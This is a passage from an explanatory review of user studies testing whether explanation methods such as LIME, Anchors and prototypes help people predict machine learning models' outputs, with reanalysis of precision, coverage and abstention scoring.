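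The third experiment used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to recognise snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Everyone saw the same ten pictures twice, so some might have noticed the snow on the second look even without the explanations.

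These results are useful to a developer looking for a fault, but finding a fault requires less knowledge of the model than predicting its outputs does. A participant who sees "Posting" at the top of an explanation can conclude that the classifier is unreliable, but she still doesn't know how it will classify a post that contains "Posting" and a dozen words about the Bible. The students who noticed the snow came closer to predicting outputs, since they could probably have guessed that the model would label a husky in snow as a wolf, but the experiment did not test this.

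### The Anchors user study

The 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues did ask people to predict outputs. The participants were 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine learning course. They worked with a model of income, trained on the Adult data, and a model of recidivism, which predicts whether people released from prison will be rearrested. For one of these models they saw LIME explanations, and for the other they saw anchors. The procedure was the same for both models:

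1. The students browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten random test records.
2. They saw one explanation and predicted the output for ten records.
3. They saw a second explanation and predicted the output for another ten.

Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The explanations were similar in length, with at most five features for LIME and one to five conditions for anchors.

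The students then predicted how a model would answer questions about two images. For each image, they predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after, choosing from the five most common answers. Half had LIME for the first image and an anchor for the second, and the other half had the reverse.

| Task | Explanations seen | User precision | User coverage | Seconds per prediction |
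|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| | One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| | One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| | Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| | Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| | One LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| | One anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| | Two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| | Two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |
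| First image | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| | One LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| | One anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second image | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| | One LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| | One anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

The income results after one explanation fit the argument from clear coverage. Students with a LIME explanation answered for 89.2% of the records, and nearly a third of their answers were wrong. Students with an anchor answered for fewer than half of the records but made no mistakes. The results for the first image fit the argument even better. The LIME explanation made students much more willing to answer, with user coverage rising from 39.8% to 71.5%, but user precision fell slightly, from 61.5% to 57.5%.

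Anchors also took less effort. Students with one anchor needed 13.0 seconds per prediction on the income task, compared with 28.5 for those with LIME, and students were faster with anchors in every other comparison too. Both groups had already completed the round without explanations, so practice cannot explain this difference. Many students said that checking a rule was easier than combining weights, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

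### Results that favour LIME

After two explanations on the income task, students with LIME had higher user precision than students with anchors (89.9% against 87.4%) and answered more often. After one explanation on the recidivism task, precision was almost the same (98.1% for LIME and 97.8% for anchors), but students with LIME answered for more than twice as many records. Speed was the only clear advantage of anchors in these two of the four comparisons on tabular data.

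The second explanation also had inconsistent effects. On the income task, it raised user precision with LIME by 21.6 points but lowered it with anchors by 12.6. On the recidivism task, it lowered user precision with LIME by 25.2 points, to below the level without explanations. If a second LIME explanation really helps people, it is hard to explain why their precision rose for one model and fell for another.

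Small samples may be part of the reason. The coverage percentages are all consistent with an even split of the students, with 13 for each method on each task. If so, each group had 130 possible answers, ten per student, and the perfect score after one anchor would be based on 56 of them. The 97.8% for recidivism would be based on only 32. A different selection of records or explanations might have changed these figures considerably.

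User coverage was lower after one anchor than without any explanation on all four tasks, and LIME would score higher than anchors throughout if "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer. The Anchors paper presents the students' caution as a strength because they recognised when a rule did not apply. In his dissertation, Ribeiro describes the same data as a trade-off, where the better method depends on whether precision or coverage matters more. He also writes that LIME gave higher precision than no explanation everywhere except for the first image, but his figures also show lower precision on the recidivism task, with 72.9% after two LIME explanations compared with 83.1% without any.

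Ribeiro concludes more broadly that people with different goals need different explanations. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, and LIME's weights give her some idea. An anchor that guarantees the refusal is little use to her, but it would help the lender's developers find where the model's output is stable.

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues also replaced the students with programs, which can apply thousands of explanations to a whole test set. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 decision trees and a neural network on each of three tabular datasets (income, recidivism and loans). One program imitated a reader of anchors and made a prediction whenever a record met the rule's conditions. Another imitated a naive reader of LIME and applied each explanation to every record, however different that record was from the one explained.

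| Data | Precision with anchors | Precision with LIME applied everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2% | 79.6–81.0% |
| Recidivism | 93.4–95.8% | 65.7–76.6% |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7% | 77.0–80.2% |

Anchors was almost certain to do well in this test because every rule had already met the 95% threshold on copies built largely from real records. Testing the rules with a simulated reader was almost the same measurement on new data. The result usefully confirms that the rules hold for records the search had not used, but the test did not measure whether a person would read them correctly.

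The naive LIME reader applies a local explanation to the entire test set, which LIME was never meant to support. The reader of anchors predicts only the records that the anchors cover, which are between 1.1% and 28.6% of the total, depending on the data and the model. This gives anchors an advantage when the two are compared on precision.

To make the comparison fairer, Ribeiro and colleagues added a more careful LIME reader, who predicts only when the explanation gives one class a high enough probability. They set the cut-off for each model so that this reader was as precise as the reader of anchors. LIME then covered more records in five of the nine cases, including all three income models, and anchors covered more in the other four. On the income data, average coverage was 17.3% to 21.6% for LIME and 7.6% to 10.7% for anchors. A real reader could not apply this method, because the right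 cut-off varied from 67% to 91% and finding it required the model's outputs on the test set. The experiment suggests that LIME explanations contain about as much usable information as anchors do, but that readers cannot tell when to rely on it.

The earlier simulation in *Nothing Else Matters* had favoured anchors more clearly, finding them more precise at any given level of coverage. Its LIME reader applied an explanation to every record within a certain distance. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a cut-off based on distance gave worse results than one based on probability, so the earlier comparison had used a weaker version of the LIME reader. They had also acknowledged in the earlier paper that the data offered "good conditions" for their method, because the models behaved simply over much of the input space; for a model of hospital readmissions, two rules covered 81% of it. They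 added that only experiments with people could show how readers would use LIME.

The simulations also make the students' perfect score on the income task harder to interpret. The average anchor applied to at most about a tenth of the income records, but the students made predictions for 43.1% of the records after seeing one anchor. Either the anchors in the user study were unusually broad, or the students made predictions for many records that the anchor did not cover and their own ideas about income contributed to the score.

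Each anchor applies to so few records that a reader needs several to understand the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted a selection method called submodular pick to choose anchors that together cover as many records as possible. For the decision-tree model of recidivism, one random anchor covered 4.8% of the test records on average, while ten well-chosen explanations covered about half. Anchors covered more records than LIME at the same precision when submodular pick chose the explanations, but neither method was clearly ahead when they were chosen at random. These figures are for a reader who remembers all ten explanations and applies them without error. The students in the user study saw at most two for any model.

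## The case that most explanations do not help

In the Anchors study, students usually predicted a model more accurately after seeing explanations, but the design could not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations. To isolate that effect, Hase and Bansal tested all five kinds of explanation on movie reviews and census records. They found clear evidence of improvement only for LIME on census records and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. They concluded that many explanation methods may not noticeably help people understand how a model will behave.

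### Four changes to earlier designs

In the forward test, participants predicted outputs for inputs that had not been explained to them. Three earlier studies, by Nguyen, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and Bang and colleagues, tested people on the same inputs that the explanations covered. This allows leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer without conveying how the model works. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original input, so it does not state the output for the edited one.

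Participants' predictions before they saw any explanation served as a baseline. This matters because an explained example also shows the model's output, and people may learn a good deal from the output alone. Suppose someone studies 16 explained census records and then predicts 75% of the model's outputs correctly. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether she would have scored 60% or the same 75% after studying 16 unexplained records. Hase and Bansal write that no earlier evaluation had included this comparison.

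Ribeiro and colleagues picked their test records at random, so a student could do well by guessing the true label. Students had high precision on the recidivism task before they saw any explanation, perhaps partly because they had general ideas about who is likely to reoffend. Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong model outputs to remove most of this advantage, and used a screening test to check that participants understood the balance.

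They also required an answer for every input, so every input counted towards the score. When people may answer "I don't know", user precision counts only the inputs they do answer, which favours explanations that apply to very few inputs, as some of the anchors did.

### Participants and procedure

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal wanted this background because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. The students came in person, earned $15 an hour and worked through spreadsheets with an experimenter guiding them. Before the test they took short lessons on the task and their explanation method, followed by a quiz. Two students scored too low to continue, and the researchers discarded the data of a third, who had finished implausibly fast.

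That left 29 people, the number Hase and Bansal give in their conference slides. Ten of them took a second test with a different dataset and kind of explanation, for a total of 39 tests. The researchers randomly assigned people to the ten combinations of two datasets and five methods until each had at least three complete tests. They then assigned all remaining participants to the composite display.

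Both tests followed the phases described earlier, with 16 or 32 items in each round of predictions. Everyone working on the same kind of data received the same inputs, so no method got easier inputs than another, but each additional participant added less information.

Some students had to leave early, so Hase and Bansal counted only the items that a participant had answered both before and after seeing the explanations. This left 2,166 responses, 1,103 from the forward test and 1,063 from the counterfactual test. Of the 2,166 responses, 1,144 were about reviews and 1,022 were about census records. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not reliably predict who answered correctly.

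### The results

The table below gives the change in accuracy after people saw the explanations, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a change at least this large, in either direction, if the explanations had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Method | Text, both tests | Tabular, both tests | Forward, both kinds of data | Counterfactual, both kinds of data |
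|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 (.834) | **+11.25 ± 8.83 (.014)** | +5.70 ± 9.05 (.197) | +5.25 ± 10.59 (.309) |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 (.704) | +5.01 ± 8.58 (.234) | +0.86 ± 10.48 (.869) | +5.66 ± 7.91 (.140) |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 (.421) | +1.68 ± 10.07 (.711) | −2.64 ± 9.59 (.566) | **+9.53 ± 8.55 (.032)** |
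| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 (.756) | +5.27 ± 10.08 (.271) | −0.92 ± 11.87 (.876) | +2.48 ± 11.62 (.667) |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 (.486) | +0.33 ± 10.30 (.952) | −2.07 ± 8.51 (.618) | +7.36 ± 9.38 (.122) |

The forward and counterfactual columns contain the same 2,166 responses as the text and tabular columns, grouped by test instead of by data type. LIME's gain of 11.25 points on tabular data is therefore an average over the two tests. Hase and Bansal write that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation here, but they do not report the two gains separately, so most of the gain could come from either one. The prototype gain is also an average, over reviews and census records.

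In their slides, Hase and Bansal give the LIME result as a rise from 70.74% to 81.99%, and the prototype result as a rise from 63.13% to 72.66%. They calculated each final figure by adding the gain to the average starting score of all participants in that column, so these are not the raw scores of one group.

On text, the changes ranged from −1.93 to +3.80 percentage points, and none was close to statistically significant. The best result was 66.47% accuracy, with the composite display, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants got about a third of their predictions wrong, even though they saw 16 explained examples in one test and an explanation beside every item in the other.

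The composite display did not clearly help on either kind of data. People who saw it had a LIME explanation too, yet their accuracy barely changed, which is surprising if LIME really adds 11 points on census records. The other three explanations may have distracted them from the LIME explanation. The LIME group may also have scored high, or the composite group low, by chance.

### What the wide intervals allow

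A non-significant result does not show that a method has no effect. The interval for LIME on text runs from −8.59 to +10.57 points, so the data are compatible with LIME hurting, making no difference or helping considerably. The interval for the composite display on text reaches +14.89. To conclude that a method makes practically no difference, a researcher would need a narrower interval, such as −2 to +2, that excludes every effect large enough to matter.

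The intervals are wide because there were few participants. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 179 answers from a handful of people carry much less information than 179 from different people. Hase and Bansal allowed for this with a block bootstrap. They repeatedly drew new samples from the study's participants and items, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the change each time. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate might vary in another study.

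A typical interval in the table is about ±10 points, or a standard error of about 5, so many useful methods could fail to produce a significant result. A method that truly adds 5 points would produce one only about one time in six, and the true gain would have to be about 14 points to produce one four times in five.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the interval is ±10 points, an estimate has to exceed 10 to be significant, so if the true gain is 5, any significant estimate of it will be more than twice the true size. LIME's 11.25 points may be too high for this reason, even if LIME does help.

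The table also does not show that LIME is better than Anchors on census records, even though only LIME's result is significant. LIME's gain is 6.24 points larger, with an interval of roughly ±12 if the two groups are independent, so Anchors could easily be the better method. LIME's gain on census records is 10.26 points larger than its gain on reviews, with an interval of roughly ±13. These results suggest that LIME works better on tabular data than on text, but they do not establish it.

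Hase and Bansal also ask readers to treat the results cautiously, and note that other methods may improve simulatability even though their study did not measure the effect precisely enough to show it. The study therefore supports the claim that most of these explanations have not been shown to help in a test designed to measure this, which is weaker than the claim that most explanations do not help.

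### Whether the two gains could be chance

The table contains 20 comparisons. If no method worked, each would have a 5% chance of a p-value below .05, so about one of the 20 should be significant by luck, and two were. With 20 independent comparisons, two or more would be significant about 26% of the time, and two or more would be significant gains about 9% of the time. These percentages are only a guide, because the comparisons share responses.

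One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons the threshold falls from .05 to .0025, and neither LIME's .014 nor the prototypes' .032 is below it. Counting only the five methods in one column gives a threshold of .01, which LIME still misses. LIME would pass with at most three comparisons, and prototypes with only one. The correction is strict when comparisons overlap, and it makes real effects harder to detect. LIME's gain may still be real, but it needs support from other studies before anyone relies on it.

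Each result may also come from only a few people. One user test could yield at most 64 responses, 32 from each kind of simulation, so the 179 responses for LIME on census records may come from as few as three students. With a group that small, a bootstrap tends to understate how much a new group of students might differ, and one in nine of its samples would consist of the same student drawn three times. The true interval may therefore be wider than ±8.83.

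Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation. A group that does unusually badly in the first round will tend to improve in the second, even if nothing has changed, because it is unlikely to be as unlucky again. Hase and Bansal checked for this. In each column, the largest gain came from a group whose first-round score was above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. They also estimated the first-round scores with a statistical model that pulls low group averages towards the overall average, which reduces the effect of an unlucky start.

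### Practice and earlier exposure

Participants answered the same items twice, and every group saw explanations in between. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but seeing the same examples and questions again might help by itself. A control group that repeated everything without explanations would have separated the two effects.

The other methods can partly substitute for this control. In the forward test, the average change across the five methods was close to zero, and three of the five changes were negative. If practice had added several points, the explanations would have had to cancel most of that gain, which seems unlikely. On census records, the average gain with the four methods other than LIME was about 3 points, so practice could account for only a small part of the 11.25-point gain with LIME.

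The prototype result is easier to doubt. In the counterfactual test, all five methods showed a gain, from 2.48 points for decision boundaries to 9.53 for prototypes. The four methods other than prototypes gained about 5 points on average. If that average gain came entirely from a second attempt at the same items, prototypes themselves would have added only about 4 points.

The same numbers also suggest that an explanation placed beside the question may help somewhat whatever its format, and that the study was too small to detect this for each method separately. The average gain across the five methods in the counterfactual test is about 6 points, with an interval of roughly ±4 if the groups are independent. The real interval is probably wider, because the groups saw the same items and so are not fully independent. Participants received no new information about the edited inputs between the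 two rounds apart from the explanations, which makes a large practice effect hard to believe. But without a control group, we cannot tell how much of the 6 points came from the explanations.

The design could also have hidden part of the benefit. Given the numbers of responses, at least 30 of the 39 user tests must have included both the forward and the counterfactual test. In those cases, students began the second test after seeing explanations of outputs on the same kind of data. If they had learned anything lasting from those explanations, it would have raised their "before" scores in the second test and left less room for a measured gain.

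### Which network the prototype group predicted

Unlike the other methods, the prototype method has its own network, and Hase and Bansal do not say explicitly whether participants were predicting that network or the original one. They call the method a neural model that also produces an explanation, and they adjusted the prototypes to explain the original model for the composite display only. This suggests that participants who saw prototypes alone predicted the prototype network.

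The notes to their code, *InterpretableNLP-ACL2020*, are consistent with this, since they describe a script that gathers the test data using "trained neural and prototype models". But the script would have needed the prototype network to produce the explanations, whichever network people were predicting. Everyone working with the same kind of data also received the same inputs, and when Hase and Bansal discuss sample reviews, they give one output for all the methods. The two networks may have agreed on those reviews, or everyone may have predicted the original network.

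If participants predicted the prototype network, the gain of 9.53 points shows at most that people can learn to predict a model built around known cases. A developer would have to replace her existing model to benefit. The comparison with LIME would also be uneven, because the two groups would have predicted different networks. If participants predicted the original network, the gain is more impressive, because the explanations came from a separate classifier that sometimes disagreed with that network.

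### Memory, unnatural inputs and small models

Some students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples during the prediction rounds. A low score on the forward test may therefore mean that students forgot explanations they had understood at the time. The results for prototypes fit this account. Scores fell by 2.64 points in the forward test but rose by 9.53 in the counterfactual test, where students could still see the explanation. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input.

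The choice of examples may also have put LIME and Anchors at a disadvantage. Ribeiro and colleagues had used submodular pick to select examples for their coverage. Hase and Bansal did not select for coverage, because it has no equivalent for prototypes or decision boundaries and may not suit text. They acknowledge that LIME and Anchors might do better in forward simulation with examples selected for coverage. They also gave every method the same number of examples and let participants read at their own pace, so participants may have spent more time on methods with long explanations.

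The edited reviews in the counterfactual test often make little sense. For example, one describes a film as "vibrant with devoid events". The random edits to census records can also produce records of people who could not exist. Hase and Bansal defend the unnatural reviews by saying that a model will still give some output for them, and that they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. But people who use a model at work will mostly see ordinary inputs, and their knowledge of language or of people's lives may help them more with those.

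The balanced test sets also make the study differ from ordinary use. The model had misclassified half of the original inputs, a far higher share than in the full test data, so the score does not estimate how often a person would predict the model correctly in practice. An explanation might help people predict typical outputs but fail on the unusual cases that make up half of the test.

Both models were small networks typical of their time. The review model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Hase and Bansal adapted it from a design for whole documents, cutting it down to handle single sentences. The results do not show how well people could predict a much larger model, with or without explanations.

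### A follow-up with hotel reviews

A later study, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), repeated part of this work with a larger model, more participants and a separate control group. It asked 173 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. The other was BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text. The logistic regression classified 87.8% of reviews correctly and BERT 89.8%, while people manage only about 60%. The researchers chose the task partly because people are poor at it, so participants would have few firm ideas of their own to confuse with the model's behaviour.

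There were seven groups of about 25 people each. Two of these, one for each model, never saw explanations. Everyone worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they did not have to remember much. For each training review, a participant did the following:

1. She guessed the model's output.
2. She then saw the real output and the model's confidence, and, unless she was in a control group, the review with its important words highlighted.
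3. She edited the review to lower the model's confidence, while the output, the confidence and any highlights updated as she typed.

Participants followed the same steps for the test reviews, which never had highlights. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts, far more than the 16 examples in the earlier forward test.

The explanations still did not improve predictions. Participants who saw LIME explanations of BERT predicted 56.4% of its outputs correctly, compared with 57.1% in the control group. After allowing for the different sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated LIME's effect at −0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to 5.4. This interval is a little over half as wide as the one for LIME on movie reviews, and a gain of 10 points on this task is implausible given this result. The estimate for integrated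 gradients, which calculates each word's importance from inside the network, was −1.2 points. Even for the logistic regression, where the highlights showed the model's actual weights, the estimate was only 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7.

The low scores suggest that participants learned very little about how BERT classifies reviews. Scores in the five BERT groups ranged from 55.7% to 60.5%. A person who always answers with her own opinion, and is right about 60% of reviews, would match the output of an 89.8% accurate model about 58% of the time if her mistakes were unrelated to the model's. If nobody could learn to predict the model in 90 minutes, the test may have been too hard to reveal differences between explanations.

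The editing task was better at revealing the benefits of explanations. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group its highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class. These participants reversed BERT's output for 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group, although they were no better at predicting it. People who had trained with LIME explanations reversed it for 7.7%, a difference from the control group that could be due to chance. They did not ignore the explanations, since about half of the words they replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth. LIME therefore did not help even on a task that detected a benefit from another explanation.

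This supports the earlier finding that LIME does little to help people predict what a text model will do. It does not test the two positive results, because Arora and colleagues used neither tabular data nor prototypes, and their participants never saw an explanation while making a prediction.

More recent studies use only parts of the design. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares how well people understand the two formats, using both forward and counterfactual simulation. However, its forward task can include an explanation of the same input whose output participants have to predict, and in its counterfactual task they have to find a change that alters the output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* keeps the two rounds of counterfactual predictions, with and without an explanation, but uses a language model instead of people. Explanations that named the most important word changed the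 language model's accuracy by about a point or less, while those that quoted the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points.

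## Whether people should be allowed to answer "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues let students answer "I don't know", and anchors gave the highest user precision. Hase and Bansal made people answer every time, and LIME improved their predictions on census records more than anchors did. User precision excludes "I don't know" answers, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Suppose a student answers for 43 of 100 records and gets them all right. Her user precision is 100%. If she had to answer for the other 57 too, and tossed a coin each time, she would get about 28 of those right and her accuracy would be roughly 72%. Any of the 2018 results can be converted in the same way:

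accuracy = user precision × user coverage + 0.5 × (1 − user coverage)

| Explanations seen | Income | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 71% |
| One LIME | 66% | 77% |
| One anchor | 72% | 62% |
| Two LIME | 81% | 64% |
| Two anchors | 73% | 71% |

These figures are a new calculation from the averages that Ribeiro and colleagues published. They are approximate, because multiplying average precision by average coverage gives the exact share of right answers only if students' accuracy was unrelated to how often they answered.

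After rescoring, each method scores higher in two of the four comparisons. On average, anchors lead by 13 points in user precision but trail LIME by 3 points in converted accuracy. LIME adds about 10 points to the score without explanations and anchors add about 7, close to the gains of about 11 and 5 points that Hase and Bansal estimated on census records. The match is partly luck, since LIME's average combines a gain of 27 points after two explanations on income with a loss of 7 after two on recidivism. With about 13 students per group, the 3-point difference between the methods could also be chance. Still, most of the apparent disagreement about which method is better disappears once both studies count every record.

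The results for the image questions change even more. Students chose from five answers, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. If each "I don't know" is counted as a random guess, students score 47% and 51% on the two images with LIME, and 43% and 42% with anchors, although user precision with anchors was above 90% on both.

### Whether abstentions hide knowledge

People may do better than chance when they guess. Frary (1988) reports in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that when people return to questions they had skipped, they answer correctly more often than random guessing would predict. Some people skip questions because they are timid or wrongly believe that guessing will lower their score.

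An experiment on memory measured this more directly. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round the students had to answer everything and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second they could skip questions, and they earned one shekel for a right answer and lost either one or ten for a wrong one. About half of the students chose from five options, with these results:

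| Round | Share of given answers that were right | Right answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every question answered | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Skipping allowed, a mistake costs one shekel | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| Skipping allowed, a mistake costs ten shekels | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The averages imply that somewhat more than a third of the withheld answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. But in a survey experiment on political knowledge, people who had chosen "don't know" did no better than chance when they then gave their best guess (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2007, *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*).

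The task probably determines which of these findings applies to the *Anchors* students. Before they saw any explanation, their confident predictions about income were right only 54.8% of the time, so their less confident guesses would probably have been no better than chance. Their confident predictions about recidivism were right 83.1% of the time, and they may well have known something about the records they skipped.

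On recidivism, students who saw one anchor skipped about three quarters of the records. If they had guessed right on about 70% of those, they would have matched the LIME group's 77% after one explanation, assuming the LIME group's own guesses were coin tosses. That is plausible, because the students would have scored about 71% on recidivism before they saw any explanation. Their score of 62% after one anchor is lower, but reading a rule is unlikely to have made them forget what they already knew. The anchor probably made them cautious about records they could have predicted without it.

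If both groups guess equally well, the same method wins each of the four comparisons at any success rate from about 40% to 98%.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

Another way to score the answers is to give one point for a right prediction, subtract *c* points for a wrong one and give nothing for abstaining. The average score per record is then

user coverage × [user precision − *c* × (1 − user precision)]

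For two LIME explanations on the income task, with *c* = 5, this is 0.785 × (0.899 − 5 × 0.101), or about 0.31. The other income results are as follows:

| Explanations seen | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | −1.36 |
| One LIME | 0.33 | −0.80 |
| One anchor | 0.43 | **0.43** |
| Two LIME | **0.63** | 0.31 |
| Two anchors | 0.47 | 0.15 |

At *c* = 1, the order is the same as in the coin-toss calculation, because the converted accuracy is half of this score plus 0.5. The rule also matches what Frary calls formula scoring, which subtracts enough for each wrong answer that someone guessing at random scores zero on average. With two options, that penalty is one point.

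When a mistake loses five points, one anchor moves from third place to first. It overtakes two LIME explanations when the penalty reaches about 3.5 points. Two LIME explanations are therefore the better choice unless a wrong prediction does a lot of harm, in which case the single anchor is better. The anchor's lead at high penalties is fragile because it depends on there being no mistakes in what were probably 56 answers, and three mistakes would have put it behind.

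A high penalty does not favour anchors in every case, either. When students had seen two explanations of the income model, they scored higher with LIME at both penalties. On recidivism, students who had seen one LIME explanation had the best scores of all at both penalties, 0.53 and 0.49.

The penalty *c* for a wrong answer also determines when a person should answer. If she thinks her prediction has probability *p* of being right, she can expect to gain *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). She should therefore answer only if she is more than 50% sure when *c* = 1, or more than 83% sure when *c* = 5. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students to answer only when "very confident", which one student might take to mean 70% and another 95%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) deals with the same problem in tests of language models and proposes stating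 the threshold in the instructions, for example 90% with a penalty of 9.

People respond to such penalties. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, participants who stood to lose ten shekels answered an average of 26.9 questions, while those who stood to lose one answered 30.9. The *Anchors* students would probably have abstained more if they had known that they would lose five points for a mistake. Without explanations they lost 1.36 points per record, which they could have avoided by never answering. The scores at *c* = 5 therefore apply the penalty to answers that students gave without knowing about it, and students who knew might have done better with any of the explanations.

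### What each rule rewards

Hase and Bansal did not let people answer "I don't know" because user precision can favour what they call "overly niche explanations". For example, a rule might always be right but apply to only one record in 100. A reader who answers only for that record has a user precision of 100%. If she has to answer for all 100 and tosses a coin for the rest, her expected accuracy is 50.5%.

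Anchors are prone to this because, as *MaNtLE* (2023) notes, the method often gives up coverage to reach high precision. In the experiments in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), anchors always exceeded the 0.95 precision threshold. Their coverage was relatively high for decision trees and random forests, but not for a more complex model made with LightGBM, which builds many trees in sequence. Both papers propose competing methods, but their point about coverage agrees with the low figures that Ribeiro and colleagues published for their own method.

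Forced answers have a different weakness, because they cannot show whether people know the limits of what they have learned. Consider two readers who each predict 100 outputs:

- The first knows 40 of the outputs, knows which 40 they are, and tosses a coin for the rest. She gets about 70 right.
- The second also gets 70 right, but she is equally unsure about every record.

Both readers score 70% when they must answer every question. If they may abstain and each mistake loses five points, the first reader earns 40 points by answering only what she knows. The second would lose 80 points by answering everything, so she does best to abstain throughout and score zero. The first reader's knowledge is far more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on their own prediction or run the model.

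A test without an "I don't know" option can also make people guess when the explanation gives them no basis for a prediction. In one item from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the review begins "A bittersweet film", the model's output is positive and the anchor is the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaces "bittersweet" with "teary", and the model's output changes to negative. The anchor no longer applies, so a reader who understood it perfectly should answer "I don't know" when asked to predict the new output. Because she had to choose an output, her score would reflect her own sense of the words more than her understanding of the anchor.

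### A test that reports both scores

Researchers can avoid choosing between the two rules by using Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure, which Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) call the Quantity-Accuracy Profile. To adapt it to explanations, researchers would first have participants predict every output and rate their confidence in each prediction. Participants would then go through the same inputs again, but this time they could abstain, and they would be told the penalty for mistakes. Researchers would also have to run both rounds before showing participants the explanations, to provide a baseline.

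The first round would measure how well people predict the records they later skip, so the coin-toss assumption would no longer be needed. If readers of anchors matched readers of LIME in the first round and had higher user precision in the second, they would have learned as much about the model and have a clearer sense of the limits of that knowledge. If they did worse in the first round, they would know less about the model overall, despite their high precision in the second.

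Researchers could also use the confidence ratings to calculate precision and coverage at any level of caution. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues did this only for simulated readers.

Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 study collected both kinds of score, and later work on simulatability has often collected only one. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing explanations with people or language models, scores the plain accuracy of their predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests the explanations that language models write for their own answers. It lets readers conclude that they cannot infer an output, and it scores the precision of explanations separately from their generality.

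*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) came closer to the combined design. Participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without explanations, then used an explanation to predict the model's output and recorded their confidence. These answers are enough to calculate accuracy and to estimate what would happen if people withheld their less confident predictions. However, the researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so participants could score well by giving the true label. Their confidence might depend more on how clear the text was than on what the explanation taught them about the model.

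## Whether the gain on tabular data appears in other studies

Students in Hase and Bansal's study predicted a census model's output about 11 points more accurately after seeing LIME explanations, but that result may come from as few as three people. Other researchers have asked people to predict a system's output from a table of features, often with much larger groups. The experiments below tested related explanations rather than LIME itself, including feature weights from another method, if-then rules and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would alter the output, so it is similar to a decision-boundary explanation.

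Many experiments on how well people understand a model do not test whether they can predict what it will do. Some ask which features the model relied on, which participants can answer by reading the feature names off the explanation.

### Why tables may suit these explanations

A census record has about a dozen named features, and the same values recur across records. If half the people in the data are married, a reader who learns how being married affects the model's prediction can apply that to half of new records.

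In an invented example, a table has ten features, each with four equally common values. A participant studies 16 LIME explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test, and each lists five features picked at random. Any given value has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one explanation, so when the participant gets a new record, she has already seen a weight for about nine of its ten values. Sixteen explanations of movie reviews, with five words each, would give her weights for at most 80 of the thousands of words that reviewers use, and a new review might contain hardly any of those 80.

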